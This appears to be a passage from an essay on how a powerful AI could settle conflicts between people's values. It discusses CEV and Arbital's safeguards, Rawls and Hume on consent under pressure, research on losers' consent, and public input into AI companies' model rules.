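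A judge might stop an obvious catastrophe, but would find it hard to recognise a good future. Yudkowsky thinks that any future, however good, will contain something that horrifies people today. Someone from 1800 who looked at the America of 2000 might well have rejected it. Looking also tempts people to interfere. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks might inspect their AI's plans and be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. Arbital's example of a compromise is to have a volunteer inspect the plans in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer says no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

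Arbital also proposes a vote by the people who contributed to the project. They might fear that 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would allow people to create artificial minds and hurt them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each contributed, and predicts whether they would find the first result too horrible to allow.
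3. If they would, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power.
4. It predicts the contributors' vote on this fallback, and shuts down safely if they would reject that too.

Contributors are not allowed to reject a tolerable result to get a fallback they expect to like better, so the AI removes such tactics from its model of them. Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice because people who would ignore others if they had the power can hardly complain when others ignore that part of them.

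Neither check protects Mara much. The Last Judge looks at the whole future and might approve it without noticing her. The contributors' vote is another prediction, and it is about people she didn't choose. The vote also gives the AI's builders a protection that nobody else has. Cederborg's repair would do more for an individual loser, because it lets each person block hostile wishes about themselves.

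### Agreement under pressure

A's delegates signed the exchange, and they did well for most of A by giving up the matter Mara cared about most. An agreement she had signed herself would be a much better answer, since she could have refused. The delegates can say she authorised them to bargain if she helped to choose them and can vote them out. But if they appointed themselves, "someone for you agreed" means little more than that somebody else agreed.

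Agreement can also reflect fear. Rawls discussed Braithwaite's example of Luke and Matthew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and objected that giving people shares according to their "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Matthew gets more because open conflict would hurt him less, which has nothing to do with what either man deserves or needs. The same objection applies to groups A and B if A gets part of what it wants on bodies as well as the land because it is more likely to win a fight. A can tell B's members that they agreed and that fighting would have been worse for them. Both statements may be true, but they only give B's members a prudent reason to accept the terms, which is no reason to think them fair.

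In a 1748 essay, Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man remains under the captain's authority, but he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If an AI governed everyone, nobody could leave its rule either. A group that signed an agreement because it would otherwise live under the AI with no say in its conduct would have consented in much the same way. Negotiators can reduce this pressure by first setting a tolerable disagreement point, such as the court's even split, but someone must be strong enough to enforce it.

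Nobody can tell an infant, "You agreed to this," because whoever spoke for the infant was guessing, as an extrapolating AI would be. People who can speak for themselves are in a different position. Neuman argues in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a language model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well as opinions.

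Defenders of negotiation can point out that a settlement usually leaves losers something and lets them try again. B gets 8 points from the exchange, and would get nothing if A's majority won separate votes on both matters. This is a good answer to B as a group, but not to Mara, who does worse under the exchange than under the even split. A could compensate her, for instance by letting members like her choose their land first, though land may be a poor substitute for what she lost.

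Reopening a settlement helps only if people can still undo its effects. They could repeal a rule about bodies but not restore an ancient forest. CEV also has a way to reopen decisions, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to change its rules if people "scream", or if it predicts that they will. He hopes that people will eventually be wise enough for their direct votes to replace its predictions. But the AI responds to what humankind as a whole would want, so it may not change anything when only one person objects.

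### A truce or shared principles

Rawls called an arrangement a *modus vivendi* if each side keeps it only because it is the best that side can get for now. It is like a treaty between hostile states that either state would break if it became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people with different outlooks support the same principles for moral reasons of their own, and would still support them if they gained power. His main example was religious toleration. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe at first put up with each other because neither side could win, but many of their descendants came to think that toleration was right.

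Losers are safer under an overlapping consensus, since the winners have reasons to respect its terms even when the losers are weak. Gabriel suggests human rights as principles for AI that might win such support worldwide. Some people accept human rights because they believe human life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizen and state, or because the rights promote welfare. Groups A and B might likewise agree that nobody may alter another person's body by force, A because it reveres the body and B because it respects choice.

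Principles that everyone supports tend to leave the hardest disputes open. A and B could accept every human right and still disagree about the forest. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights not to suffer harm, but agree much less about rights to goods and services. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were little represented.

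For such disputes they may have to begin with a truce and hope that respect grows from it, as it did with toleration. An AI that enforced the truce would protect the weaker side if the balance of power shifted. But the AI could also make it hard to renegotiate terms that the weaker side had accepted only because it was weak. A clause that lets either side demand new talks would help, if the old terms stayed in force until both sides accepted new ones, but the stronger side may refuse to accept it.

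In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), a talk on an article written with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel argues that designers should align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. On this view, designers must be able to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects, so it isn't enough for the AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. That would give Mara an explanation she could dispute, but she still wouldn't know who runs the process. Daniel Bashir observes in a personal blog post on Gabriel's work that Gabriel largely leaves that question aside.

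### Who counts, and how much

Anyone the procedure leaves out loses before it starts. CEV would extrapolate the values of every living human and weight them equally. Arbital argues that people who want to be fair and give others no reason to fight over the AI will probably settle on this rule, because it is simple and already covers everybody who takes part in politics. The rule also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unkind.

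Arbital leaves out other mammals, partly because people might be mistaken about how much animals matter, and partly because an extrapolated animal might want something dreadful, such as to rule over other animals. It leaves out the dead because the living can decide to honour their wishes. Extrapolated humans could include either group later if they wanted to. But Arbital also notes that animals cannot get angry or withdraw their support, and that the dead cannot complain. The same is true of an isolated tribe. The decision about whom to include therefore depends partly on fairness and partly on political convenience, and an animal's advocate could reasonably object to the role of political convenience.

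The reader who commented on the Arbital page objected that equal weights take influence away from the people best placed to resist. If so, the two aims conflict, because a designer would have to give powerful people more weight to keep the peace. With equal weights among eight billion people, a team of 1,000 that could seize the AI would hold one eight-millionth of the total. The reader also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to be fair. The dictator could share all resources equally or leave everything as it is, but people would have grounds to object to either.

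This objection gives strong reason to doubt that equal weights will prevent conflict, but little reason to doubt that they are fair. Weighting people by their power might persuade those who could wreck the project to accept it, but everyone else would have Rawls's complaint about threat advantage. Equal weighting is also a simple rule, which outsiders could check in an AI's instructions more easily than a list of special shares. Any departure from it would encourage every group to demand more.

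In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that a fair rule would matter if its supporters stayed out of politics. He complained that Yudkowsky's theory discounts the political struggle before anyone builds the AI. Yudkowsky had called arguments about politics a distraction because he thought careless researchers with good intentions were more likely than terrorists to cause a disaster. Hibbard replied that large companies and governments would probably build powerful AI before Yudkowsky's small institute did, and that the American government would take over the institute's work if it succeeded. As a precedent, he cited the government's attempt to suppress Professor George Davida's work on an encryption device after Davida applied for a patent in 1977. Even if CEV failed safely because people's wishes did not converge, somebody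 else could still build an AI without it.

Hibbard also wanted people to keep interacting with the AI, instead of having it calculate their collective wishes in advance. That would give losers a chance to be heard after seeing the results. The political complaint also applies to negotiation. Even if delegates from every country agreed on excellent terms, those terms would not bind a company that built its own AI without joining the talks.

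### What losers accept in practice

In a 1997 study of 11 European democracies, the political scientists Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found that people who had voted for losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than those who had voted for winning ones. The gap was smaller in countries where parties usually share power, because losers there were more satisfied, and winners less satisfied, than in countries where the winner governs alone. Anderson and four co-authors developed this research in *Losers' Consent* (2005), which treats the losers' willingness to accept defeat as essential to democracy's survival.

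These findings support settlements that leave each side something. But they come from comparing countries that differ in many other ways, so they cannot show that sharing power caused the satisfaction. Losers in an election can also hope to win the next one, so people may be less willing to accept a defeat that an AI makes permanent.

In 1984, researchers working with the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their experiences with the police and the courts, and they interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. They cared about having a chance to speak and about whether officials seemed honest and polite. An AI that predicted their wishes without talking to them would offer none of this, however accurate it was.

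Experiments reported in 2019 by the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues were less encouraging. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. An earlier field experiment by Esaiasson and others, in Swedish schools, found that taking part personally did the most to make a decision seem legitimate. The two results are compatible, since people may value their own vote and still resent losing. They suggest that we shouldn't rely on either method's procedure to reconcile people like Mara to losing, and that an outcome she resents less would probably work better.

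High acceptance can also be misleading. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley asked some students for their views on a work target. Students who spoke only after the experimenter had set the target, when their views could no longer change it, still thought the process was fairer than students who never spoke did. A designer could use this finding to make losers feel better about an AI's decision without giving them any influence over it, and satisfaction surveys would not reveal that they had none.

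### Public input to AI companies' rules

AI companies have begun to ask the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, the software behind the Uber consultation in Taiwan, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. A small model trained on the public version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and less biased on nine social dimensions.

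The voters fell into two groups, and statements that divided them did not enter the constitution. One was that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. People still ask the model questions on which these two rules conflict, and other parts of its training determine how it answers, so leaving both out is not necessarily neutral.

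Neuman worries about this kind of consensus because training can make a model recommend moderation and compromise on everything, and a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into clusters with incompatible values. Neuman wants models to represent each position accurately and show its consequences. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites 2025 research that found that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions. People who lose after a summary leaves out their view may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

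The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company used one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, for the Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should behave, compared their answers with its rulebook, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. In each case the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

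In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that today's main training methods do not make controversial answers politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses choosing rules with putting them into a model. Training on human ratings or on a constitution is a way to put rules into a model, and either experts or the public could choose those rules. The reply is right about the methods, but the complaint still applies to current practice, because the public has rarely chosen the rules.

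A bigger survey wouldn't settle how to choose between conflicting values either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal weighting, weighting by population, consensus and priority for the worst-off each express different moral priorities. It calls for researchers to report which views their safety limits exclude, who set those limits, and whether the limits suppress some groups more than others. People on the losing side could then at least see what had happened to their views.

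*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (late 2026) found that there was still a substantial gap in the tools for including conflicting values on a large scale. It explores using AI representatives to gather public input on AI safety. These representatives could reach far more people than a survey of 1,000, but someone who loses because their representative misjudged them has not agreed to anything. A company that used AI representatives could let people read what theirs said, correct it before the vote, and appeal afterwards.
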